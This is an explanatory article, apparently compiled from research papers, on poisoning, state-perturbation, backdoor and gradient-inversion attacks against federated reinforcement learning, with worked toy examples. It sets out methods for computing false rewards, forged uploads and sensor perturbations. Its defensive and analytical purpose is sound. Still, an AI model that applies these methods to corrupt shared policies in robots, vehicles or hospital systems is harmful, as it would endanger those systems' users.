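# Adversarial and privacy attacks on federated reinforcement learning

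## How federated reinforcement learning works and who sees what

In federated reinforcement learning (FRL), many agents train one decision-making policy together without sharing their raw experience. Each agent, such as a robot, a vehicle, a hospital's computer system or a networked sensor, learns from its own surroundings and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server. The server combines these changes and sends the result back. Two families of attack exploit this arrangement. In a poisoning attack, a participant corrupts its contribution to damage or steer the shared policy. In a reconstruction attack, someone reads an honest agent's contribution and reconstructs the private experience that produced it.

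### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state s, which describes its situation, and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r, a number that scores the step, and moves to a next state s'. These four items make a transition, written (s, a, r, s'), and the sequence of transitions from one run is a trajectory. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, a reward function, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent usually starts without knowing the rewards or the probabilities and has to learn from what it observes.

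Its aim is a high return, meaning the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and in most current work it is a neural network with parameters θ. Value functions estimate the expected return. V(s) estimates it from state s, and Q(s, a) estimates it from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

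*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, sorts methods by what the agent learns. Policy-gradient methods adjust θ directly to raise the expected return J(θ). Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, write the gradient as

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇ log p(τ; θ) ]

where τ is a trajectory, R(τ) its return and p(τ; θ) the probability that the policy produces it. That probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment's factors do not contain θ, so they vanish from the derivative of the logarithm, and what remains is the sum of ∇ log π(a | s; θ) over the steps of the trajectory. An agent can therefore estimate the gradient without a model of its environment. It runs a batch of trajectories, multiplies each one's sum by its return, averages the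 products into an estimate g, and updates θ ← θ + ηg, where η is the step size. Actions from high-return trajectories become more likely. Since the return multiplies everything else, a false reward passes straight into the update.

Value-based methods train a network to predict Q(s, a) and choose the action with the highest prediction. For each transition the agent computes a temporal-difference target:

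y = r + γ max Q(s', a')

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next move, as the network currently estimates it. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.9 and the best next move has an estimated value of 10. Then y = 10, and if the network had predicted 8 for Q(s, a), training raises that prediction. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) uses the standard loss for this, ½(Q(s, a) − y)². With y held fixed, its gradient is (Q(s, a) − y)∇Q(s, a), so the numbers an agent uploads depend on the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

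Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. The policy is the actor, and a second network, the critic, estimates the value function. Judging actions against the critic's estimate makes the policy gradient less noisy. This noise is a main reason plain policy-gradient training can be slow.

### Why agents train together

All these methods can need a lot of experience. Each real-world trial takes time, costs money or wears out equipment, and in some settings nobody can collect more experience on demand. Fan and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to train a clinical decision support system but has only its own admission records, whereas several hospitals together would have more.

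In an older remedy, parallel reinforcement learning, many agents send their trajectories to a central server, which learns from all of them. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why this may not be feasible. Sending raw trajectories takes a lot of communication, which burdens small Internet of Things devices, and in fields such as medicine the trajectories contain sensitive data. Agents in FRL send model updates instead. Joining can substantially reduce the number of trajectories an agent needs. Fan and colleagues proved a bound on this number for their own algorithm that shrinks in proportion to 1/K^(2/3) when K agents take part, so with eight agents it falls to a quarter of its single-agent value.

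Robot navigation is one current use of FRL, and *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) proposes an aggregation rule for it that accounts for difficulty and improvement. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) describe FRL as already widely deployed in robotics, autonomous driving and Internet of Things networks. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents personalised healthcare and smart infrastructure as prospects.

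### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, often hundreds of them. A round goes like this:

1. The server broadcasts the current global model to all agents or to a selection of them.
2. Each agent runs the policy in its own environment and records a batch of trajectories.
3. The agent trains on that batch. It may stop after one gradient step, or it may go on for several, each time collecting new trajectories with its own changed policy.
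4. The agent uploads its changed parameters or its gradient. The trajectories stay with the agent.
5. The server applies its aggregation rule to the uploads, and the result is the next global model.

The most common aggregation rule is a plain average, called federated averaging (FedAvg). If n agents upload parameters θ₁ to θₙ, the new global model is (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n. If they upload gradients g₁ to gₙ, the server updates the model itself with step size η, using θ ← θ + (η/n)(g₁ + … + gₙ). The two methods give the same result when each agent takes one local step and all use the same step size.

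Uploading parameters and uploading gradients stop being equivalent once agents take several local steps, because from the second step on each agent computes its gradient at a different θ. Local steps reduce communication. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, every agent took 50 local steps in each of 200 rounds, so it uploaded 200 times over 10,000 training steps. The later journal version, Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, gives 5 local steps per round. Fan and colleagues use no local steps, and their agents send the server a gradient computed from each round's trajectories. He and Anle also have agents upload gradients, but of the value network. The choice affects privacy as well as communication, since parameters uploaded after 50 steps contain the accumulated effect of 50 gradients and do not show any one of them separately.

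FRL agents act separately, whereas agents in the related field of multi-agent reinforcement learning typically share one environment, where each agent's actions affect what the others face. Ma et al. and Fan et al. give every FRL agent its own copy of the same task, while Fang et al. allow environments and rewards to differ between agents. In both setups, a malicious agent can affect the others only through the global model.

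### A round with four agents

A toy example shows how far that reach extends under plain averaging. Four warehouse robots each come to a junction where the right aisle is open and the left one is blocked. Turning right earns a reward of 1, turning left earns 0, and either turn ends the run. The policy has a single parameter θ, and a robot turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The server broadcasts θ = 0, so at first the robots turn right half the time.

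At θ = 0, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for a right turn and −0.5 for a left turn. Left turns earn no reward, so they add nothing to the estimate, and each robot's gradient is 0.5 times its share of right turns. Suppose the four robots each do ten runs and turn right 4, 5, 6 and 5 times. Their gradients are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25. With a step size of 4, chosen large to keep the arithmetic short, they upload parameters of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0.

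If the fourth robot misbehaves, it might swap the rewards before it trains, so that left turns earn 1 and right turns earn 0. Its five left turns then give a gradient of −0.25, and it uploads −1.0. Or it might skip training and upload an arbitrary number, such as −7.

| Fourth robot's conduct | Uploads | New global θ | Chance of a right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
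| Trains on swapped rewards | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, −1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Forges its upload | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, −7.0 | −1.0 | 27% |

Swapped rewards slow the learning down, but the forged number reverses it. With n agents, changing one upload by d moves the average by d/n, and a plain average sets no limit on d. To bring the global parameter to any value t, the fourth robot uploads 4t minus the sum of the other three, here 4 × (−1) − 3 = −7. An attacker who has to guess that sum will miss the exact target but can still reverse the learning. This is why Fang and colleagues remark that even one malicious agent can skew FedAvg. A larger federation dilutes each upload, but an attacker can compensate with a larger change. Among 100 agents, the same shift of 2 requires an upload 200 away from the honest value, which would be easy to spot, but plain averaging doesn't check for it.

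The harm also carries over into the next round's data, because the honest robots collect their next trajectories with the policy they have just received. In federated learning from fixed datasets, a bad global model does not change the honest participants' data. At θ = −1 the robots turn right only 27% of the time, so fewer runs earn a reward, and the expected gradient towards the right turn drops from 0.25 to about 0.20. Fan and colleagues call this dependence of the data on the policy non-stationarity, and give it as one reason robust methods from supervised learning do not transfer directly to FRL.

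### Who holds which information

How much an attacker can do depends on what it can observe. Ma and colleagues tabulate the knowledge of the parties to show that their attack respects the privacy rules of a federation. In outline:

| | Server | Honest agent | Malicious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | yes | yes | yes |
| Individual uploads | all | its own | its own |
| Trajectories | none | its own | its own, genuine and falsified |
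| The attacker's aim and limits | no | no | yes |

The malicious agent in this scheme takes part like any other member and learns about the environment's transition probabilities and reward function only through its own observations. Several earlier attacks on single-agent reinforcement learning needed full knowledge of the environment, which Ma and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Fang and colleagues define the attacker's knowledge differently. They assume that the attacker always knows the aggregation rule. In their partial-knowledge setting, it also knows the updates of the agents it controls but no others, while in their full-knowledge setting it knows every agent's updates. An ordinary participant could not obtain the other agents' updates through the protocol, so full-knowledge results are best read as a worst case for the defender.

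Researchers disagree more sharply about the server. Fan and colleagues assume a trustworthy server that can run the policy in its own copy of the environment and collect trajectories. Ma and colleagues object that giving a server access to local environments itself leaks private information. How reasonable the assumption is depends largely on the task. If the task is to control a simulated robot, the server can run another simulation without learning anything about anyone. The assumption is harder to meet for the hospitals in Fan and colleagues' opening example because, as they point out, nobody can generate admission records synthetically.

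The global model can reveal more about other agents than the table may suggest. In a two-agent federation that uses a plain average, either agent can recover the other's upload exactly by doubling the new global model and subtracting its own upload. In the four-robot example, the same kind of calculation gives the fourth robot only the sum of the other three uploads, 3.0. Any one agent's contribution becomes harder to isolate as the federation grows, though *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns of inference attacks on aggregated models.

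### Where an attacker can act

The first point an attacker can target between an agent's environment and the server is the agent's local experience. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the rewards, observed states or actions from which a participating agent learns, then lets that agent train and report as normal. The agent may belong to the attacker, or it may be an honest participant's device that an outsider has compromised. Ma and colleagues describe an easy method, in which the attacker buys an Internet of Things device that takes part in a federation and feeds false signals to its sensors.

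The second point of attack is the upload. In model poisoning, the attacker ignores what the agent has experienced and sends the server forged numbers, as the fourth robot did with its −7. Fault-tolerance theory calls such an agent Byzantine, a broad term for an agent that may send any vector, whether from malice or hardware failure. In Fan and colleagues' model, a Byzantine agent may behave properly in one round and not in the next. The server keeps no history of any agent, so it has to evaluate each round's uploads separately.

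Fang and colleagues exclude manipulated rewards and environments from their study because they consider them often impractical, whereas Ma and colleagues regard them as the more likely threat because they require less access. The two positions fit different attackers. An attacker who controls an agent's software can forge the upload and has little need to falsify rewards, but one who can reach only the agent's sensors can alter the upload only by feeding the agent false experience.

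An attacker can use either kind of poisoning to make the policy perform badly (an untargeted attack) or to make it behave in a way the attacker has chosen (a targeted attack).

The third opening is any place where an attacker can read individual uploads. The server is one such place because it receives each agent's contribution separately before averaging them, and the connection between agent and server is another. He and Anle consider an attacker who obtains gradients from the server or intercepts them on the way. This attacker changes nothing and need not be a member of the federation, but does need a copy of the value network that produced the gradient. He and Anle also give the attacker some prior data resembling the private data, which they limit to 0.3% of the training set. An honest but curious server operator would already have the network and the gradients.

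The experimental evidence for all these attacks comes from simulated tasks, not from attacks on deployed federations. Ma and colleagues used environments from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems. These ranged from CartPole, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, to HalfCheetah, where it makes a jointed figure run. Fang and colleagues used CartPole, a lunar landing task and an inverted pendulum, and He and Anle used control and driving tasks. Damage is easy to measure in such tasks. Ma and colleagues ran the global policy through 100 test episodes after every round and recorded its mean reward. The doctored sensor is hypothetical, and Fan and colleagues cite faulty robots and inaccurate clinical records as reasons to want fault tolerance but do not report a case in which either spoiled a shared policy.

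## Reward poisoning by a participating agent

When the fourth warehouse robot swapped its rewards and then trained as usual, the shared policy still improved, but more slowly. Ma and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2024) looked for a way to choose false rewards that would do more damage for the same amount of change. In their attack, one agent runs the policy honestly, alters the rewards it received by a limited amount, trains on the altered record and uploads the result.

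### The attacker's problem

Ma and colleagues write the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks false rewards R̂ for every local step of every round, so as to minimise a loss that depends on the final global model θ(T). The rest of the problem describes how the federation trains, since the attacker can reach the global model only through that process. With agent n as the attacker, it looks like this:

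| Part | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Start of round p | θᵢ = θ(p−1) | Every agent starts from the current global model |
| Honest training | θᵢ ← argmax J(θ; Oᵢ) | Agent i improves its policy on its true trajectories Oᵢ |
| Malicious training | θₙ ← argmax J(θ; Ôₙ) | Agent n does the same on a record with false rewards |
| Budget | D(R̂, R) ≤ ε | The false rewards stay within distance ε of the true ones |
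| Aggregation | θ(p) = A(θ₁, …, θₙ) | The server combines the uploads |

J is the training objective of whichever algorithm the agents use. In practice, an agent takes gradient steps towards the maximum of J instead of finding it. The distance D is the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole reward sequence. The budget therefore covers all the rewards of a local step together, and it renews at the next local step.

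The journal version gives two reasons for a budget: a malicious member wants to avoid detection, and an outsider who has compromised someone else's device cares about the cost of the attack. The first reason is weaker than it looks. The server never sees any rewards, so a cap on reward changes hides the attack from it only to the extent that the cap keeps the resulting upload inconspicuous. The cap makes more sense on a compromised device whose owner might look at the reward log.

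The preprint's general formulation also allows false states and actions, but the algorithms in both versions change only rewards.

### Choosing the false rewards

The attacker can't solve this problem exactly because it can't see the honest agents' trajectories, so it can't work out how a false reward now will affect the final model. Ma and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the attacker considers one local step at a time. It treats its objective J as a function of the rewards and chooses rewards that lower J as far as the budget allows.

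Let r be the list of true rewards and δ the change to it. For a small change,

J(r + δ) ≈ J(r) + ∇J · δ

The gradient here is taken with respect to the rewards, whereas ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Each entry of ∇J gives the rise in J per unit of one reward. Among all changes of length ε, the dot product is lowest when δ points directly against ∇J, which gives the attack's central formula:

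r̂ = r − ε ∇J / ‖∇J‖

Dividing by the norm gives the change a length of exactly ε, so the attacker uses its full budget at every local step. To first order, J falls by ε‖∇J‖, and the largest changes are to the rewards that affect J most.

The paper's appendix uses the discounted return as an example of J. Its gradient is the list of discount weights. In a three-step run with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, where a robot earns nothing until it reaches its goal at the last step, the gradient is (1, 0.9, 0.81) and its norm is 1.570.

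| Step | Weight in J | True reward | Change | False reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.637 | −0.637 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.573 | −0.573 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | −0.516 | 0.484 |

All three changes are negative, the earliest is the largest, and their squares add up to 1. The return falls from 0.81 to −0.76.

Lowering rewards does not by itself make an agent learn bad behaviour, though. If the robot had missed its goal and earned nothing, the same three cuts would have brought its return to −1.57, still 0.81 below the return for success. A deduction that is the same whatever the agent does leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. At the warehouse junction, if both rewards are cut by 1, a right turn earns 0 and a left turn earns −1. The fourth robot's five right and five left turns then give a gradient of 0.25, the same as the honest value.

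Deductions from the reward do harm only if they vary with what the agent does. Under the discounted return, they vary only with the length of the run, and not by much. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a reward of 1 per step, the deductions lower the return of a 10-step CartPole run from 9.6 to 6.5 and that of a 300-step run from 95.1 to 88.0. Keeping the pole up therefore still earns a far higher return than dropping it.

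The formula has more effect with the objective that policy-gradient software commonly differentiates, which multiplies each action's log-probability by the return that followed it. The gradient with respect to the rewards then depends on the log-probabilities. These are negative for discrete actions, so the formula adds to the rewards, and it adds most where the agent took an action it had given low probability. Suppose the fourth robot starts a later round at θ = 1 and turns right seven times and left three times. If the ten runs are treated as one reward sequence and ε = 1, each right turn's reward rises from 1 to 1.13 and each left turn's from 0 to 0.54. The advantage of turning right shrinks from 1 to 0.59, which weakens this robot's pull toward turning right by about 40%.

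### A private critic and a public one

In actor-critic training, agents usually upload their critics along with their policies, and the server averages both. This gives the attacker a second way to influence the others, but it also creates a difficulty. Ma and colleagues reason that the attacker needs an accurate critic to decide how to falsify the rewards and a misleading one to send, and that one network can't be both. Their attacker therefore trains two. At each local step it does the following:

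1. It runs its current policy and records the true trajectory.
2. It computes the true objective J from the true rewards and the private critic.
3. It falsifies the rewards with the formula above.
4. It computes a false objective from the false rewards and the public critic, and updates its policy on that.
5. It trains the public critic on the false rewards and the private critic on the true ones.

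At the end of the round, the attacker uploads the policy and the public critic. The next global model overwrites both, but the attacker keeps the private critic from round to round, so it continues learning throughout training. A few local steps are too few to train a good critic from scratch. This is the reported reason why VA2C-P, an earlier poisoning method for single agents by Sun, Huo and Huang, becomes less effective in a federation, where each broadcast resets its critic.

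Averaging the attacker's public critic with the others distorts how honest agents judge their actions, even though they do this on their own devices with their own true rewards. Suppose every step of a long run has a true reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, so the correct value of a typical state is 10. If the attacker reports 0.5 for every step, its public critic learns a value of 5, and averaging it with three honest critics gives 8.75. An honest agent judges an action by its advantage, r + γV(s') − V(s), which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. A blunder that ends the run should have an advantage of 1 − 10 = −9, but with the shared critic its advantage is −7.75. An ordinary good step should have an advantage of 0 but gets 0.125. The gap between the good step and the blunder therefore narrows from 9 to 7.875.

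The preprint also tests a version in which the attacker uses a single critic to choose the false rewards, trains it on them and sends it to the server. This version did less damage than the one with two critics.

### Damaging the policy or steering it

The attack is either untargeted or targeted, depending on the attacker's loss. The untargeted loss is the return of the final global policy, and the targeted loss is the distance between that policy and a target policy θ†. Ma and colleagues specify the reward change only for the untargeted attack and describe the targeted attack as the same method with the targeted loss substituted.

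Each target was a single action to be taken in every state. It was action 0 in both CartPole, which has two possible pushes, and the lunar landing task, which has four actions. In the inverted pendulum task, where the action is a continuous force between −3 and 3, the target was 3, and in HalfCheetah it was zero in all six dimensions. Success was the share of actions that matched the target or, for continuous actions, closeness to it. The poisoned policies came closer to the target than cleanly trained ones in these tests. But a cart that always pushes one way will soon drop its pole, so reaching the CartPole target also ruins the policy's performance. The experiments don't include a target that leaves most of the policy's performance intact, which would be harder to notice.

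An attacker may be unable to impose some target policies. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study a single learner in a linear Markov decision process, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of the state and action. They find that an attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in nearly all episodes, with an amount of poisoning per episode that shrinks towards zero, if another reward function, linear in the same features, leaves the rewards of the target actions unchanged and makes each target action strictly better than its alternatives in every state the target policy visits. If no such function exists, the total poisoning needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no defences.

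A learner controls a heater with low, medium and high settings and models reward as a straight-line function of the setting. The modeled reward for medium always lies halfway between the other two, so it can't exceed both. An attacker therefore can't make the learner settle on medium with only a small amount of reward poisoning.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also approximated standard deep reinforcement learning tasks as linear ones, and found that their test distinguished easily poisoned tasks from hard ones. Their conditions do not transfer directly to FRL, because their attacker controls every reward the learner receives, whereas a member of a federation controls only its own. The results still suggest that the success of targeted poisoning depends on the task as well as the budget.

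### What the theorem guarantees

Ma and colleagues prove that their attack lowers the global objective, the average of the agents' own objectives, under much narrower conditions than those of their experiments. The proof assumes that every agent takes one local step per round, the server uses a plain average, there is one attacker, and all earlier rounds were clean. It also assumes that the global objective is smooth in the attacker's rewards, meaning that its gradient with respect to them changes by at most L times the size of any change in the rewards.

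The proof follows the false rewards through a single round. They alter the attacker's policy gradient, the local step size λ scales that alteration, and averaging divides it by n. The resulting bound is

J_poisoned ≤ J_clean − ελB/n + Lε²/2

The second term on the right is the intended damage, and the third allows for curvature. B is the product of three factors: the direction in which moving the policy's parameters raises the global objective, the response of the attacker's policy gradient to its rewards, and the unit vector ∇J/‖∇J‖. B is positive when higher rewards along that vector would have led to a better global policy after training, so lowering them makes the policy worse. If B is negative, small reductions along the vector help the federation.

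When B is positive, the bound guarantees a loss for any budget below

ε₊ = 2λB/(nL)

The guaranteed loss is largest at half this budget, where it equals Lε₊²/8. (Both versions of the paper print ε₊²/8, which is correct only if L = 1.) The guarantee weakens above the halfway point and disappears at ε₊, so the theorem doesn't show that a larger budget always does more harm, although the paper's remarks suggest this. For a small fixed budget, the main term shows that damage grows with the step size and shrinks as the federation gets larger.

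It is hard to tell whether the experiments meet these conditions, because the paper doesn't estimate B or L for any task. With four agents and the paper's step size of 0.001, a budget of 1 is below ε₊ only if B is more than 2,000 times L. That is possible, since L is small when one agent's rewards barely move the global model.

The paper works out B for one simple case, with a single reward r(θ) that depends on a single parameter, the same environment for every agent and a third derivative of zero. There, B = r″(1 + λr″), which is positive if r″ is above 0 or below −1/λ. Near a peak in reward, where successful training ends up, r″ is negative. With λ = 0.001, B is then positive only if r″ is below −1,000, a curve so sharp that an ordinary training step overshoots the peak. For gentler peaks, B is negative and the theorem does not establish whether the attack succeeds.

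The preprint's experiments also depart from the theorem by using 50 local steps per round. From the second local step on, the attacker chooses false rewards for a policy that its earlier false rewards have already changed, and the honest agents have also moved away from the global model. The proof doesn't account for either change. It also covers only one poisoned round, whereas the experiments poison all 200. The journal version describes an attack confined to the latest round as the hardest case for the attacker, which seems reasonable. But honest updates in later rounds might repair some of the damage, and the theorem doesn't show that the damage accumulates. The theorem also doesn't cover the targeted attack. The evidence that the attack works over a full course of training is therefore experimental.

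### What happened in the experiments

Ma and colleagues attacked federations that used two local algorithms, vanilla policy gradient (VPG) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). VPG has no critic, while PPO is a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far an update can change the action probabilities. The tasks included CartPole, the inverted pendulum, the lunar lander, HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. The budget was usually ε = 1, the most that a single action can earn in CartPole or the inverted pendulum. The journal version averages its results over five random seeds.

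The baselines were clean federations and federations under a random attack, which cut each reward by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and ε. The journal version adds a federated form of VA2C-P.

With VPG, a single attacker clearly reduced the global policy's reward in federations of up to four agents in CartPole and Hopper and up to three in the inverted pendulum and Walker2d. The preprint notes that the damage was easy to see in CartPole and less so in the inverted pendulum. With PPO, the limit was three agents in the inverted pendulum and four elsewhere, and the gap between clean and poisoned training appeared after fewer rounds than with VPG. The preprint attributes this to the two critics. In the PPO federations, the random attack and VA2C-P left rewards close to those of clean training.

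The random attack failed even though it wasn't held to the designed attack's budget. Over a run of 300 steps, the longest allowed, reward cuts drawn between 0 and 1 add up to a distance of about 10 from the true rewards, ten times the designed attack's limit. The choice of which rewards to change, and by how much, evidently matters more than the total amount of change.

The small size of the federations is equally important for interpreting these results. For each task, the paper plots the largest federation that the attack could poison, and it reports that the attack fails against five agents in CartPole with VPG. At this budget, the attacker therefore has to make up a quarter or a third of the federation. The paper gives no numerical threshold for success, so these limits are based on a visible gap between learning curves.

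The attack also worked on larger federations under either of two conditions. In CartPole, it kept working in federations of up to 100 agents when one in four agents was an attacker. A single attacker could also poison a federation of 100 when its budget was raised to ε = 100. That budget is large for a task like CartPole. The true rewards of a 300-step run there have a Euclidean norm of √300, or about 17, so the attacker can change them by nearly six times their own size. Because the size of the gradient in VPG scales with the rewards, this attacker is also likely to send a conspicuously large upload, much like an agent that forges its upload.

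### Weighting agents by test performance

Ma and colleagues also tried a defence in which the server tests the uploaded policies before averaging them. It runs each policy for 10 episodes and weights it by its mean reward divided by the sum of all the policies' mean rewards. The server uses the same weights to average the critics. If there are only two policies, with mean rewards of 300 and 100, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

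The experiments on this defence used two agents, one of them malicious, to give the attacker as much power as possible. In the journal version, the defence reduced the harm in CartPole, Hopper and Walker2d but failed in HalfCheetah. According to the preprint, even where the defence helped, rewards during training stayed well below those of a clean federation. The weighting explains part of that gap because it never excludes an agent, and a poisoned policy that performs half as well as the honest one still gets a third of the weight.

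Negative rewards cause a worse problem. If the two policies earn 200 and −100, the formula gives them weights of 2 and −1, and the result is no longer an average in any useful sense. HalfCheetah can produce negative rewards because its reward function penalizes the effort of moving. The paper doesn't report whether this contributed to the failure there.

These tests require the server to have access to the task, which is what the paper objects to in Fan and colleagues' method. An alternative is to protect the agents themselves. *Client-Level Defense Placement for Adversarially Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ambreth, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) models the choice of which agents to protect on a limited budget as a game against an attacker who has partial knowledge of which ones are protected. In tests on CartPole, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the method did better than choosing agents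 at random or by standard learning rules, and it worked alongside defences on the server.

### Is reward poisoning realistic?

In a single sentence, Fang and colleagues dismiss reward manipulation as often impractical, citing the preprint by Ma and colleagues as an example. But in Ma and colleagues' case of the purchased device with doctored sensors, the buyer needs no access to the server or to anyone else's hardware, and doesn't have to break into the device's software.

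The example shows that someone could corrupt a reward this way, but the attacker in the experiments also has to read the current policy, compute a gradient over the whole reward sequence and adjust each reward by a precise amount. In the actor-critic version, the attacker must also train a second critic and choose which of the two to upload. Feeding false signals to a sensor doesn't give an attacker that choice, and an attacker who controls the upload could forge it without poisoning any rewards. Tampering with a sensor may also change the observed states, since many devices calculate their reward from the same readings. The tampering a buyer could easily do is closer to the random attack, which had little effect on PPO.

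The journal version offers other examples in which the learning signal comes from the public. Twitter users taught a chatbot to produce misogynistic and racist remarks, and a small number of fake clicks or reviews can push a product up a recommendation system's rankings. Outsiders normally supply the feedback in these systems, so they can give false rewards without technical access. Neither example involves a federation or requires calculating an optimal change. The examples suggest that crude reward poisoning is quite practical, but they don't show whether its effect would survive averaging with honest agents.

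The designed attack fits best where an attacker can see the model and set the rewards but can't alter the upload, for example because the device protects its training software from tampering. Training in simulation may provide such cases. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an untrusted simulator with a corruptible reward channel as a practical instance of their own threat model. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), vehicles train in digital twins, which are simulated copies of real roads and traffic updated with live data. The paper's worst-case attacker can manipulate the simulated environments, but the attack the paper describes works by altering model updates.

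Later work on FRL has mostly followed that second route. *When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) lists existing attacks on FRL, and its only entries for manipulated rewards and local environments are the two versions of Ma and colleagues' paper.

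## Perturbed states and actions during training

An attacker who tampers with a sensor may change what the agent observes, such as its position or its distance from an obstacle, without changing the rewards. On many devices this is easier than falsifying the rewards. In the driving system of Zhang and colleagues, the state consists of eight measured gaps, speeds and accelerations, and a faulty or hacked sensor could change any of them.

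This kind of attack is called state perturbation. At step t the environment is in state sₜ, but the agent observes

s̃ₜ = sₜ + δₜ

where the attacker chooses δₜ, usually within a size limit. The agent draws its action from π(a | s̃ₜ), while the environment produces the reward and the next state from the true sₜ. The agent therefore records the transition (s̃ₜ, aₜ, rₜ, s̃ₜ₊₁), in which the action and the reward are genuine and the two states may be false. When it trains, it attaches a real reward to a situation that did not produce it.

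An attacker could also edit the record after the run instead of changing the live readings, which is how Ma and colleagues formulate poisoning in general. This adds a second error for policy-gradient methods, because the recorded action no longer comes from the policy's probabilities in the recorded state. A different attack changes the environment itself, for example by blocking a path. The agent's observations are then correct, but its environment differs from the other agents' environments.

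### A reward in the wrong cell

In one example, a grid has three cells in a row, with a parcel in cell 2. A robot can move left, move right or try to pick up the parcel. Trying to pick it up ends the run and earns a reward of 1 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. A robot that moves into a wall stays where it is. Four robots each learn a table of Q-values with γ = 0.9, and the server averages the tables entry by entry. On one robot, an attacker swaps the position readings for cells 2 and 3, so δ is +1 in cell 2 and −1 in cell 3.

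When this robot picks up the parcel in cell 2, it records a reward of 1 for picking up in cell 3. When it tries in cell 3 and gets nothing, it records the failure under cell 2. If all four robots train until their values settle, the tables contain these entries:

| Cell and action | Each honest robot | Attacked robot | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, move right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2, pick up | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
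| 2, move left | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2, move right | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3, pick up | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 3, move left | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Every robot now receives the last column. In cell 2, where the parcel is, moving left has a higher value than picking up. In cell 1, moving right has the highest value. A robot that always takes the highest-valued action will walk back and forth between cells 1 and 2 and never pick up the parcel. Three of the four robots had accurate sensors, and their tables were correct until the server averaged them.

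The outcome of this example depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a detour lowers the return only slightly, so the values lie close together and a modest error can reverse their order. One attacked robot in five would still cause the loop, but one in six would not. With γ = 0.5, the attacker would need more than 60% of the robots. Honest robots correct the entries for cell 2 whenever they train there, but the next averaging step restores the error. In cells they rarely visit, they would have less true experience to correct it with.

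### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished policy

An attacker can also use the same δ in a test-time attack, against a policy that has finished training. If a robot with a correct table stands in cell 2 but reads cell 3, it moves left and leaves the parcel behind. Its table stays correct, so it acts correctly again once its readings are accurate. A training-time attack changes the parameters, so the damage outlasts the false readings, and in a federation it can reach agents whose sensors the attacker never touched.

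A test-time attacker who knows the policy can compute an effective perturbation. To make the agent's preferred action a* less likely, it can use

δ = −ε ∇ₛ log π(a* | s) / ‖∇ₛ log π(a* | s)‖

This has the same form as the formula for false rewards, but uses the gradient with respect to the observed state. Federation helps the attacker because every member holds a copy of the shared policy and can compute δ on its own device. The attacker still needs a way to alter the victim's observations.

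Test-time and training-time attacks both began in research on single agents. Zheng and Chen cite an early test-time attack from 2017, in which Lin and colleagues perturbed what trained agents observed at selected moments. In 2020, Kiourti and colleagues published TrojDRL, a training-time attack that plants a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the agent's observations. To use a backdoor, the attacker must corrupt the agent's parameters during training and later perturb the state to set off the behaviour.

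Later single-agent work extended these methods. BadRL (2024) poisons only a few steps and tailors its triggers to particular observations. *PNAct* (2025) plants backdoors in safe reinforcement learning, where the trigger δ might be a coloured patch added to an image. It assumes that a user outsources training or downloads a finished model, so the attacker controls the whole training process. A malicious member of a federation controls only its own share of the training, and its backdoor has to survive averaging with honest policies. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how other researchers extended training-time attacks from false rewards to changes in the environment's transitions.

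### State perturbation in federations

He and Anle describe three attacks on FRL. They say the one by Ma and colleagues perturbs the agents' observations, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes it as producing harmful states, actions or rewards. The other two, AdAMInG and the Normalized attack, forge updates, which doesn't fit He and Anle's statement that existing attacks focus mainly on reward poisoning and state perturbation.

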